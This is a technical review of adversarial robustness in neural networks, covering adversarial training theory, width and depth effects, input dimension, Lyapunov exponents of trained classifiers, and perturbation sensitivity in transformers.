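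The bound concerns changes in the output, which may or may not flip the decision. With a single output, no biases and an input of length √d, the output itself has standard deviation ω^(L/2). The same theorem then gives the probability that one gradient step, limited to ε per pixel, changes the sign:

P(flip) = erf(ε√(d/π))

where erf is the error function. The factor ω^(L/2) has cancelled, so neither depth nor weight variance matters. At d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the probability is 97%. Kumano and colleagues also considered lowering the adversarial loss by shrinking the random weights further, and rejected the idea because the output would then shrink towards zero for every input. By the same cancellation, it would not protect the decisions either.

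### Why the weights shrink

To study training, Kumano and colleagues add A to the ordinary loss, then replace A with its upper bound, εβω^(L/2). For a plain ReLU network, ω is proportional to the sum of all squared weights. The derivative of the bound with respect to any weight is therefore a positive multiple of that weight, so gradient descent pulls every weight towards zero, as weight decay does.

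They assume that the weights stay independent and Gaussian early in training, and that the ordinary loss does not change their variance on average. If t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, the weight variance of a plain ReLU network that starts at the edge of chaos is

σ_w²(t) = σ_w²(0) · (1 − εβt/(2N))

The adversarial term reduces the sum of squared weights at a rate that does not depend on width. That sum is LNσ_w², so the weight variance σ_w² falls more slowly in a wider network. The choice of norms affects only β. The published derivation is missing a factor of 2 in the square of an updated weight, so the variance should fall twice as fast as stated, with the same dependence on ε and N.

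Kumano and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST with ten-layer networks of 1,000 and 2,000 neurons per layer and ε = 0.3. Under adversarial training, the weight variance fell much faster than in ordinary training with or without weight decay, and it fell more slowly in the wider network. They report good agreement with the published rate. The missing factor may not have been visible because attacks with a large ε do not reach the bound, as they also found in tests on random networks. The test covers only a small part of training, since the variance fell by less than 0.1% over 2,000 steps.

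Adversarial training also differs from weight decay in how its pull depends on the weights. The pull contains the factor ω^(L/2−1), which changes rapidly around ω = 1 in a deep network. With 100 layers, this factor is about 11 at ω = 1.05 and 0.08 at ω = 0.95. Kumano and colleagues suggest that this rapid change makes gradient descent less stable.

### Deep, narrow networks without shortcuts

A plain ReLU network that starts at the edge of chaos moves into the ordered phase as its weights shrink. Its squared gradient changes by a factor of ω^L between the last layer and the first. Kumano and colleagues call the network trainable if this factor stays between a small number m and a large number M. With m = 0.0001, ω must stay above 0.63 for 20 layers and above 0.91 for 100 layers.

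Combining this condition with the formula for the weight variance gives the time at which training fails:

T = 2N(1 − m^(1/L)) / (εβ)

The time T for which a deep network remains trainable is roughly proportional to N/L, its width divided by its depth, so doubling the number of layers requires about twice the width to keep T the same. Residual networks avoid this limit because their ω never falls below 1, however small the weights become. If a residual network's initial weights are too large, adversarial training can bring it into the trainable range.

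Kumano and colleagues trained plain networks on MNIST over a grid of widths up to about 800 and depths up to about 40. Under adversarial training with ε = 0.3, a 20-layer network failed to fit the training data at width 256 but succeeded at width 512. Ordinary training reached high accuracy across the whole grid, and so did adversarial training of residual networks. The failure is therefore specific to adversarial training of deep, narrow networks without shortcuts. The finite-width drift that Caesar calculated is too small to explain it, since it lowers the typical squared gradient of a random ReLU network by only about 18% at 20 layers and width 256.

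The grid supports the roles of width, depth and shortcuts better than it supports the formula for T. Kumano and colleagues had no prediction for how long the network must remain trainable, and chose T = 160 because it matched the observed boundary. With this T and 20 layers, the critical width would be about 480 if ε is 0.1, the value their appendix gives for its version of the experiment, or about 1,450 if ε is 0.3, the value in the main text.

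A larger problem is that the formula extends a straight line well beyond the early phase for which they derived it. As ω falls, the adversarial loss falls too and pulls less strongly on the weights. Before they simplified it for small t, their solution was

ω(t) = [1 + (L/2 − 1)εβt/(2N)]^(−1/(L/2−1))

With 20 layers, the full solution takes about 19 times as long as the straight line to reach 0.63. When the straight line predicts that the squared gradient has fallen to 0.01%, the full solution gives about 4%. The experiment shows that these networks fail, but vanishing gradients may not be the whole reason.

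Xu and Li (2026) give a different reason why adversarial training may not converge. In *AT-Field*, they prove that training examples in different batches can interact in a way that makes gradient descent cycle instead of settling. Their method searches for such examples and puts them in the same batch, which improved both accuracy and robustness in their experiments. This explanation does not involve gradients that vanish with depth, so shortcuts alone might not solve the problem.

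### Capacity and accuracy after training

Robust classification may need a more complex function than ordinary classification, so Kumano and colleagues also ask whether adversarial training reduces a network's capacity. They measure capacity with the Fisher–Rao norm, which for one input is

Σ_i (w · ∂f_i/∂w)²

where w contains all the trainable weights and the sum runs over the k outputs. For a plain network that starts at the edge of chaos without biases, they obtain an expected value of

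kL · (1 − εβLt/(2N))

Initial capacity grows in proportion to depth L, but the loss of capacity grows as tL²/N. This implies that the width N should grow as L² to preserve capacity in deeper networks. In 500 steps of adversarial training on MNIST, deeper networks did start with a higher norm and lose it faster, while wider networks kept theirs for longer.

The term "capacity" overstates what this quantity measures. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by 1 + s multiplies the output by (1 + s)^L, so w · ∂f_i/∂w is exactly L f_i, and the Fisher–Rao norm is L² times the squared length of the output. (Kumano and colleagues get L instead of L² because they treat the gradients for different weights as uncorrelated.) Halving all the outputs therefore reduces capacity by three quarters under this measure, without changing any of the network's decisions.

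The accuracy of fully trained networks is more direct evidence that width matters. Kumano and colleagues trained residual networks on MNIST for 200 epochs with ε = 0.1 and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Width | 5 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8% | 13.1% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| 250 | 45.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% | 48.1% |
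| 500 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| 1,000 | 89.8% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 87.9% |

A network with five layers of 500 neurons has as many trainable weights as one with 20 layers of 250, but its accuracy is 79% compared with 48%. On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracies are 52% and 34%. Depth made little difference at most widths. This agrees with the version of the theory for residual networks, which start with very small weights in these experiments. In that version, the relative rate at which capacity is lost is inversely proportional to width and only about 11% higher with 20 layers than with five.

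Guessing gives about 10% accuracy on MNIST, so the narrowest networks had essentially no robustness. The large gains from width may partly reflect how wide a network must be for this particular training loss to work at all. The loss penalises every change in the output, including changes that leave the predicted class the same.

Wu and colleagues found that wider networks can be less stable under attack. Kumano and colleagues compare this finding with their own results and argue that width makes outputs less stable but preserves capacity. They add that the stronger effect may depend on the dataset and architecture, and their theory does not predict which it will be.

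They also acknowledge that the theory strictly covers only the start of training. Most of its predictions hold well once the width exceeds about 1,000, but for three of the six norm combinations, the bound on the adversarial loss diverged from the measured values within 1,000 steps of ordinary training, even at width 10,000. For activation functions other than ReLU and its variants, they have only a much looser bound or one that requires the signal's variance to stay constant.

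### Exact theories for simpler models

In a linear model f(x) = w·x, a perturbation of length ε can change the output by at most ε‖w‖. Because this worst case is known exactly, researchers can analyse adversarial training from start to finish instead of only near the random initialization.

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses ℓ2-adversarial training of linear and closely related models by stochastic gradient descent on Gaussian data. Each step uses a new example, and the number of steps grows in proportion to the dimension d. As d increases, the random learning curves concentrate around the solution of a set of differential equations, which hold even for large learning rates.

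The results for least-squares regression allow a direct comparison with the theory for deep networks. The adversarial loss for an example with label y is ½(|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖)². Let R be the average loss without an attack. Averaging over Gaussian data with mean zero gives the gradient

(1 + bε‖w‖/√(2R)) ∇R + (ε² + bε√(2R)/‖w‖) w

with b = √(2/π). The first term is the ordinary gradient with a larger learning rate, and the second is weight decay. Sabelli shows that adversarial training follows the same course, up to constant factors, as ordinary least squares in which the learning rate and the weight decay adapt during training.

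Adversarial training thus pulls weights towards zero in both linear models and deep networks. In the linear model, however, the strength of the pull depends on how well the model fits the data, a dependence that the theory of Kumano and colleagues leaves out. The pull need not have a lasting effect, because without label noise, and with ε below a threshold, the weights that minimise the adversarial loss are still the true ones. Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimum, unlike in ordinary least squares without noise. This difficulty cannot come from gradients that vanish with depth, because the model has only one linear layer.

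Linear models have no hidden layers, so they cannot be used to study the effect of width. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) studies a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and an adversarially trained second layer. The target is a linear function plus noise. The paper derives an exact formula for the error under attack when the width N, the number of examples n and the input dimension d all grow in proportion. The formula closely matched simulations at d = 100 and n = 300.

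The error was lowest at infinite width when there was no attack, but extra width generally increased the error under attack. Without noise and for ε up to 0.5, the best width was finite but still larger than n. When ε was at least 1 (about 10% of the input's length at d = 100), adversarial training did worse at every width than always predicting zero.

This contradicts any general claim that width helps adversarial training. It does not contradict the trainability result of Kumano and colleagues, because a network with one trainable layer does not need to preserve gradients across many layers. Its hidden neurons are also fixed, so extra width only gives the output layer more random features to combine. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) instead analyses how networks learn features from structured data, where both robust and non-robust networks can minimise the training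 loss.

The type of data and the choice of attack also matter. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) described adversarial training of linear classifiers exactly when the number of samples n and the input dimension d grow in proportion. Their model's inputs contain several groups of features that differ in usefulness and robustness. They found that defending the non-robust features during training helps, and that protecting all features uniformly works well.

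Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate perturbations that leave the correct answer alone from those that change it. If the true classifier is w*·x, a perturbation preserves the true score only if it is perpendicular to w*. For Gaussian inputs of length about 1, the probability that such a perturbation of length at most ε can flip a trained linear classifier is

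2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function and θ is the angle between the trained weights and w*. At d = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, an angle of 10 degrees leaves 37% of inputs vulnerable, and an angle of 30 degrees leaves 83%. The random-network theory has no true classifier to compare with, so it cannot make this distinction.

Vilucchio and colleagues also studied adversarially trained models with more parameters than the task needs. Extra parameters could lower the overall error under attack but leave more of the initially correct predictions vulnerable to attacks that preserve the true score. Some of these trends reversed when the number of parameters was extremely large.

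### Width in large-scale adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how adversarial training scales on CIFAR-10. They trained residual networks with 28 to 82 layers and 6 million to 316 million parameters, using up to 100 million synthetic images and changes of up to 8 out of 255 to each pixel. The 82-layer networks trained successfully, which is consistent with the prediction about shortcuts, but these networks also contain normalisation layers, which the theory omits.

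Increasing the network size and the amount of data together made the most efficient use of a larger computing budget. With high-quality synthetic images, the best number of parameters grew as the budget to the power 0.56, and the best number of images as the budget to the power 0.43. With ten times the computation, the best network therefore has about 3.6 times the parameters and trains on 2.7 times the images. The previous best model was too large for its budget. With the same computation, a network a third of its size was about one percentage point more accurate under attack. A larger budget raised the record from 71% to 74%.

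The scaling laws use only the total number of parameters, so these results do not isolate the effect of width. But they show why a theory that does not include a dataset cannot recommend a width for practical use. Kumano and colleagues can estimate how wide a network must be for training to start properly, but not when adding images would help more than adding neurons.

Results from smaller experiments and other kinds of model are also mixed. *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports that the gap between training and test performance under attack did not grow sharply with width or depth in convolutional networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) finds that larger language models need fewer examples during adversarial training but use computation less efficiently.

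Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however much computation and data researchers use. In a small study, people also gave only about 90% of the attacked images their original labels, because some perturbations had changed what the images appeared to show. Training a network to keep its output constant under every permitted perturbation would then be the wrong goal for about one image in ten.

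## Where small changes matter in trained image classifiers

According to theorems on random networks, the distance to the nearest adversarial example is about 1/√d of the input's length. Training could in principle move the decision boundary much further from real images, because a perturbation this small does not change what a photograph shows, but in most experiments ordinary training has not done so. Unlike in random networks, sensitivity in trained networks varies greatly from one input to the next and is often highest near the decision boundary.

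### Adversarial distances before and after training

De Palma and colleagues took the residual architecture from their random-network experiments and trained it on two-class tasks. The MNIST task was to distinguish odd digits from even ones. The CIFAR-10 task was to distinguish aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. Average accuracy on MNIST was 99.8% on training images and 99.4% on new ones. On CIFAR-10 it was 98.8% on training images and 82.5% on new ones. To attack the network, they searched for the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that changed its prediction.

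Training left the median distance from real images to the boundary almost unchanged on MNIST and made it about three times shorter on CIFAR-10. De Palma and colleagues also attacked images made of random pixels, and training shortened the distance for these on both datasets. Training on MNIST therefore moved the boundary closer to random images but not to digits.

They suggest that MNIST is easier because its digits share a plain background and fill most of the image, so a network can place them far from the boundary. Objects in CIFAR-10 vary in size, angle and background. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with a gap of 16.3 percentage points between training and test accuracy, and may have relied on noise-like patterns. They also suggest that gradient descent produces less robust networks than Bayesian inference. This now looks doubtful, since the corrected tests by Feng and colleagues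 found Bayesian networks about as fragile as ordinary ones.

Training also partly preserves the distribution of distances to the decision boundary. In a random network, the share of inputs within a short distance r of the boundary is proportional to r. De Palma and colleagues found this linear relation in trained networks for random-pixel images, but for real images it held only in the middle of the range. Few real images lay very close to the boundary, because the networks classified most of them with high confidence.

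These results agree with the random-network theory to within a factor of about three. But each dataset has only one image size, so the results do not show whether the distance shrinks as 1/√d after training.

### Enlarged images

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues tested this directly in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). In their version of the law, an attacker who changes every pixel by ε can change the output of a random ReLU network with the usual initial weights by about ε√d. They proved this for fully connected and convolutional networks, but not for residual ones.

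One experiment varied the input dimension d without changing image content by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, copying each pixel into a square block. Separate convolutional networks, all with the same number of parameters, were trained for each size. After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d. Attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range also succeeded in changing the predicted class of a larger share of images as d increased. Accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size.

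The loss gradient can grow just because a network becomes more confident, so the changed predictions are the more important result. In another experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of gradient penalty and with adversarial training. Under attacks of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, the share of changed predictions depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm, whichever training method they used. This suggests that trained networks are close to linear over such short distances, even if they are not over the larger distances in the curvature experiments.

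High dimension alone cannot explain the result for enlarged images, because an equally robust classifier exists at every size. It averages each block of copied pixels and passes the resulting small image to a classifier for the original size. If an attacker changes every pixel by at most ε, each average also changes by at most ε, so the attack is no more powerful than one on the original image. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) likewise argue that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of adversarial examples. Their claim concerns the best robustness any classifier could achieve, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the robustness of trained networks.

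Ordinary training did not find the averaging solution, but adversarial training came close. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strengthened adversarial training, vulnerability grew more slowly with √d and eventually stopped following that relation. This barely reduced accuracy until vulnerability had nearly stopped depending on image size. Networks for large and small images were then about equally vulnerable at any given accuracy.

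The random initial weights are a plausible explanation. The pixels in a block are equal in every training image, so training a fully connected network never changes the random differences between the first-layer weights for those pixels. An attacker can exploit these differences by raising the values of some pixels in a block and lowering others. Adversarial training includes such perturbations, so it can reduce the differences. The argument is only approximate for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions, including some that span two blocks.

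Consistent with this explanation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images, and the gap between them increased as √d. They suggest that away from the training data, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialisation. Early stopping reduced vulnerability, while the last few points of test accuracy came with much larger gradients.

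### Photographs at different resolutions

Copied pixels add no information, but a real photograph contains more detail at higher resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, shrinking them from 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way. But this time adversarial training gave a much better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones, so the extra detail was useful.

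*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports a less regular pattern on resized images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but it was also poor for the smallest images under all but one of the attacks.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, covering three datasets, four architectures and four training or defence methods. For each network, they measured the mean squared pixel change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

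The table shows some of their results for photographs of 30 kinds of food. It gives the root-mean-square change as a percentage of the pixel range. The last row gives the prediction for a random linear classifier with two classes, assuming pixel values have a root-mean-square size of 0.5.

| Network | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.35% | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
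| EfficientNet | 0.34% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.37% | 0.22% | 0.14% | 0.13% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.78% | 1.22% | 0.93% | 0.75% |
| Random linear classifier | 0.74% | 0.37% | 0.19% | 0.12% |

The ordinarily trained networks were within a factor of about two of the random linear classifier at every size, which is surprisingly close given that they started from weights trained on ImageNet and had to distinguish 30 classes. The adversarially trained network withstood perturbations more than twice as large as the baseline at 64 pixels and about six times as large at 400.

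The rate of decline fits the 1/√d law less well. From 64 to 400 pixels per side, √d grows 6.25-fold, so the required change should shrink by the same factor. In the table, it shrank between 2.4-fold and 5.3-fold. When the task was to identify which of ten AI image generators had made a picture, the robustness of two of the ordinarily trained networks fell by factors of about 10 and 11, faster than the law predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that image size has a stronger effect when a classifier has to rely on weak cues. The predicted decline therefore appears widely after training, but its exact rate depends on the task and the network.

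One architecture resizes every image to 224 pixels per side and passes it through a frozen image encoder, so most of the network was identical at all four image sizes. The change needed to fool it on the food images still shrank 2.6-fold. The number of pixels the attacker controls therefore seems to matter even when the network stays almost the same.

### Whether the geometry of the data makes attacks inevitable

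Shafahi and colleagues also proved a theorem that covers every classifier, trained or not. Suppose that images fill the cube in which every pixel lies between 0 and 1, and that a class has a density of at most U there. If the classifier assigns that class to no more than half of the cube, then the probability that an image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε is at least

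1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

This form, given by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, corrects an error in the published exponent. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and at least 99.3% of its images are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. For d = 3,072, a distance of 1 is about 3% of a typical image's length, the same order of magnitude as in a random network.

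Real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, which makes U enormous. To estimate this part's volume, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues created at least 30,000 altered copies of the images in each class and measured the volume of a box that contained them all, which they write as exp(−λ_c d). For a dataset of vegetable seeds, the average λ_c rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96, so the share of the cube that a class occupies shrinks at least exponentially with d.

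With λ_c = 0.80, the theorem gives a guarantee only when the root-mean-square pixel change exceeds about half of the pixel range, whereas successful attacks typically needed changes of 0.1% to 1%. The theorem therefore does not explain why these networks are fragile or establish whether a much more robust classifier exists. A small volume does not ensure that one exists, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

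### Lyapunov exponents of trained networks

Comparisons of typical distances leave out how sensitivity varies between inputs. In an infinitely wide random network, the stretch factor χ1 is the same at every input of settled length. In a trained network, one can instead measure the finite-time Lyapunov exponent at each input x:

λ(x) = (1/L) ln s_max(x)

Here s_max is the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the input to layer L. The exponent λ is positive if small input changes grow in at least one direction, and negative if they shrink in all directions. The term "Lyapunov exponent" comes from the study of chaotic systems, where it measures how fast nearby trajectories separate over time. In a network, layers take the place of time steps. For a very deep and infinitely wide random network, λ is close to ½ ln χ1 at every input.

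Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, mapped this exponent for tanh networks. They first used 40,000 points in a plane, divided into two classes by a circle. The networks reached at least 98% accuracy. In narrow, deep networks, the points with the highest exponents formed ridges along the decision boundary. The direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge, and a small step in that direction changes the class.

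Ridges form because the output has to change from −1 to +1 between neighbouring points of opposite classes. If two such points are 0.02 apart, a network of any depth must stretch the difference between them about 100-fold. This requires an exponent λ of about 0.58 with 8 layers and 0.29 with 16. Consistent with this, Storm and colleagues found that the total stretching on the ridge, Lλ, levelled off as depth increased, and at a higher value when the points were more densely packed.

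They also varied the initial weights of a network with 8 layers of 50 neurons, setting the weight variance 18% below, equal to, or 22% above the value at which signals neither grow nor shrink. The exponents started out mostly negative, near zero or mostly positive, respectively. During training, all three distributions of exponents moved towards one centred on zero.

This result limits the use of the random-network theory for predicting what happens after training. In a random tanh network, the adversarial distance contains the factor χ1^(−(L−1)/2), so it depends strongly on the initial weight variance when the network is deep. If training removes the difference in exponents, it probably also removes most of this dependence. The evidence comes from one small architecture on a two-dimensional task, with a narrow range of initial variances.

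### Width and the MNIST experiment

As Storm and colleagues increased the width, the ridges gradually disappeared and the exponent became nearly the same at every input, as in the infinite-width limit. They suggest that a wide network can separate the classes without reshaping its hidden layers, because the random hidden neurons already give the output layer enough features. To test this, they trained only the output weights of a network with two random hidden layers. Its error fell as width increased but stayed higher than that of a fully trained network.

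Wide networks lack ridges but may be no more robust than narrow ones. Storm and colleagues measured the exponent at the last hidden layer, before the output weights are applied. The output still has to change sign at the boundary, and in a wide network the output weights can make that change steep enough. Wang and colleagues also proved that lazily trained wide networks have adversarial examples close to most inputs. Storm and colleagues say only that networks that learn in these two ways may differ in how easily an attacker can fool them.

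The MNIST network had 16 layers of only 20 neurons each and reached 98.88% accuracy. An extra layer of two neurons, inserted before the output, allowed the 784-dimensional inputs to be drawn in a plane. Only that layer and the output layer were retrained. The digits formed ten clusters. Exponents were small or negative at the centres of the clusters and much larger around them.

Test images with higher exponents were more likely to be misclassified. Predictions for these images were also more uncertain, as measured by the entropy of the average prediction of ten networks trained from different initial weights. Both findings are consistent with exponents being high near decision boundaries, although neither is a measurement of distance to a boundary.

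Storm and colleagues then followed an attack that gradually changed a 9 until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the boundary, and fell again on the other side. The sensitivity at the original image therefore understated the effect the attacker could have further along the path. In a wide random network, by contrast, the gradient barely changes before the attacker reaches the boundary.

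### When a decision boundary has a ridge

Storm and colleagues did not prove that high exponents must mark a boundary. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out when they do in a model that they could solve exactly. Two equally common classes have Gaussian inputs with variance σ² in every direction, and their means are a distance D apart. The best possible decision boundary is the flat surface halfway between the means. Let r be the signed distance of an input from this surface, and let α = D/σ². The correct probability of the positive class is then

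p = 1/(1 + exp(−αr))

A network that has learned this function perfectly has a gradient of length αp(1 − p). The gradient is longest at the decision boundary, where p = ½, and is perpendicular to the boundary there, so the probability changes fastest when the input moves straight across it.

One step earlier, the network computes a single number, the logit, whose sign determines the class. The form of the logit depends on the loss function used in training:

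| Training loss | Logit | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error with labels +1 and −1 | tanh(αr/2) | (α/2)(1 − tanh²(αr/2)) |
| Cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss | αr | α |

A network trained with squared error is most sensitive to small input changes at the decision boundary, while one trained with cross-entropy is equally sensitive everywhere. The two networks make identical decisions and have identical adversarial distances, so sensitivity maps can look completely different for equally robust classifiers.

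The choice of loss also affects the estimate |f|/‖∇f‖ that worked well for random networks. With cross-entropy, this ratio is |r|, the true distance to the boundary. With squared error, it is sinh(α|r|)/α, which can be far too large. Suppose the class means are 4σ apart, so the best classifier is 97.7% accurate. For an input at the centre of its class, the true distance is 2σ, but squared error gives an estimate about 186 times as large. This happens because the output is almost flat there and becomes steep only near the boundary, much like the exponent along the attack from 9 to 4.

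Even the best classifier in this model has adversarial examples at a distance of order 1/√d relative to the input's length. If the midpoint between the classes is at the origin, a typical input has length about σ√d, because it contains noise in every dimension. A distance of 2σ is therefore 2/√d of the input's length, or 3.6% at d = 3,072. In this model, a trained network with adversarial examples at that distance would be as robust as its accuracy allows. Photographs do not contain independent noise in every dimension, so finding adversarial examples at the same distance in an image classifier does not show that the classifier is close to optimal.

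When the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, sensitivity can even have a local minimum at a boundary. On the boundary between two classes, both have probability *a*, and the third has 1 − 2*a*. *a* is ⅓ where all three classes meet and approaches ½ far from that point. Panahi and colleagues proved that, going across the boundary, the sensitivity of the probability outputs has a local minimum there when *a* is below about 0.379 and a local maximum when *a* is above it.

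A probability changes fastest near ½, which helps to explain the minimum. Near the meeting point, each class has a probability of about ⅓, and a step off the boundary into one class raises that class's probability towards ½. The most sensitive direction still points straight across the boundary, so it can reveal a boundary that the size of the exponent would not.

Panahi and colleagues checked the formulas on small tanh networks with two inputs and four hidden neurons. The two-class network was 83.67% accurate, compared with 83.69% for the best possible classifier. Its peak sensitivity was 0.507, where the theory gives 0.5. A similar three-class network had the predicted minimum at *a* = 0.35 and the predicted maximum at *a* = 0.40.

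The hidden layers, where Storm and colleagues measured their exponents, are less predictable, because a hidden layer can stretch differences that don't affect the output. In one example, the output uses only one of the two neurons in the last hidden layer. At the boundary, the layer stretches differences by a factor of 1.01, and nearly all of that stretching reaches the output. At a distance of 1 from the boundary, the factor is 2.04, but the part that reaches the output is only 0.42. The exponent is therefore highest away from the boundary, where the decision is not especially sensitive. Panahi and colleagues prove that the hidden layer has a ridge at the boundary if the output's sensitivity falls off fast enough on both sides and the layer does little stretching that doesn't affect the output.

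### Penalising large exponents during training

If large exponents indicate fragility, reducing them during training might make a network more robust. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) tried this on neural ordinary differential equations in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*. In these networks, the signal changes continuously over a time interval instead of passing through separate layers. A residual network is the version with fixed-length steps.

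Their task was to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, a standard test known as two moons. Their penalty averages the exponent over the training points, counting values below 0.05 as 0.05 so that it acts only on larger ones. The signal evolved for 10 units of time. They compared a model that applied the same transformation throughout with one that applied five simpler transformations in turn.

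Penalising the exponent over the whole interval had little effect on the decisions. In the first model, exponents fell by about the same amount almost everywhere, but the final linear layer compensated by amplifying the smaller differences.

Penalising only the early part of the interval worked better. The penalty covered the first 2 units of time for one model and the first 6 for the other, because most of the untangling of the crescents happened early. The ridge near the centre of the plane faded or disappeared, and the strip of low-confidence predictions around the boundary became wider. The models still separated the data. Shortening the penalised interval also saves computation, since the amount of computation the penalty needs grows with the square of the interval's length.

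Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that this makes the networks more robust. Their evidence is mainly a set of plots, and a wider low-confidence strip does not by itself move the boundary further from the data. It may still help by making attacked inputs easier to detect, because an input that has only just crossed the boundary would have an uncertain prediction.

Panahi and colleagues also tested a penalty on two moons, but with a different aim: to keep sensitivity concentrated at the boundary and suppress stretching that doesn't affect the output. They started from a trained network with four neurons per layer and included a further term to keep the logits close to those of that network. They compared the penalty with the same amount of further ordinary training. The hidden layer stretched differences more at the test point than at the nearest boundary point for 0.12% of test points with the penalty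 and 19.2% without it. Accuracy was about 97% in both cases.

They also report that the median of |f|/‖∇f‖ was 2.18 with the penalty and 0.95 without it, and interpret this as greater robustness. But this ratio rises whenever the output flattens away from the boundary, as in the squared-error example, even if the boundary does not move. Since part of their penalty is meant to keep the boundary in place, the increase is weak evidence that adversarial examples are further away.

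Attacking networks trained with these penalties would provide stronger evidence. Kuehn and Wöhrer leave image classification to future work, but they note that their penalty is closely related to gradient penalties, which have raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

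## Sensitivity to small perturbations in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. Nearly all language models are transformers. The recursions for plain networks do not describe a transformer, because it processes a whole sequence of vectors at once and then receives its own output as new input.

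The input is also discrete. A transformer replaces each token with a fixed vector, its embedding, and the experiments below make tiny changes to these vectors. Someone who only types text cannot make changes this small, because replacing one token with another moves the embedding much further. Jones (2026) reports in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* that the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, lie up to 1.21 apart, while many of the perturbations in these experiments are shorter than 0.001.

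Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention adds to each token's vector a weighted average of the vectors at its own and earlier positions, so a change to one token can affect every later one. Let X be the token vectors, A the attention weights and W a fixed weight matrix. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, split the effect of a small change δX into two parts:

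δ(AXW) = A(δX)W + (δA)XW

The term A(δX)W averages the changes at different positions, so it can amplify them only if W stretches them. The term (δA)XW arises because the perturbation also alters the attention weights, and it can amplify the perturbation further.

Before each step, normalisation rescales every vector to a standard length. This removes the component of a perturbation that lies along the vector and divides the rest by the vector's size. The residual connection skips the normalisation and the step, so it preserves the component that normalisation removes.

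A language model generates text by appending a token to its input and running again. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) therefore distinguishes a perturbation's growth across layers from its growth across generated tokens. Experiments can also pick up rounding error, an artifact of the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

### Random transformers and what training changes

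Researchers extended signal-propagation theory to random transformers between 2022 and 2024. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) tracks the correlations between pairs of tokens in the same text. If all these correlations reach 1, the token vectors become parallel, a failure called rank collapse. This resembles the ordered phase, in which different inputs become alike, except that it happens to tokens within one text.

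*Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens as interacting particles that move through the layers. It finds an ordered phase in which the tokens collapse together and a chaotic phase in which they move apart. Two exponents, one for the token geometry and one for the gradients, predicted how well a transformer would train. *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for the sizes of signals and gradients and uses them to train models with 1,000 layers.

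Song, Li and colleagues (2026) compared random and trained transformers directly in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They took eight trained models with 28 to 48 layers and created 156 untrained versions by replacing the weights inside the layers with random ones. They then ran 96 long documents through each network. At every layer, they measured how far a document's average token vector lay from that of the other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens, and how many directions its tokens varied in.

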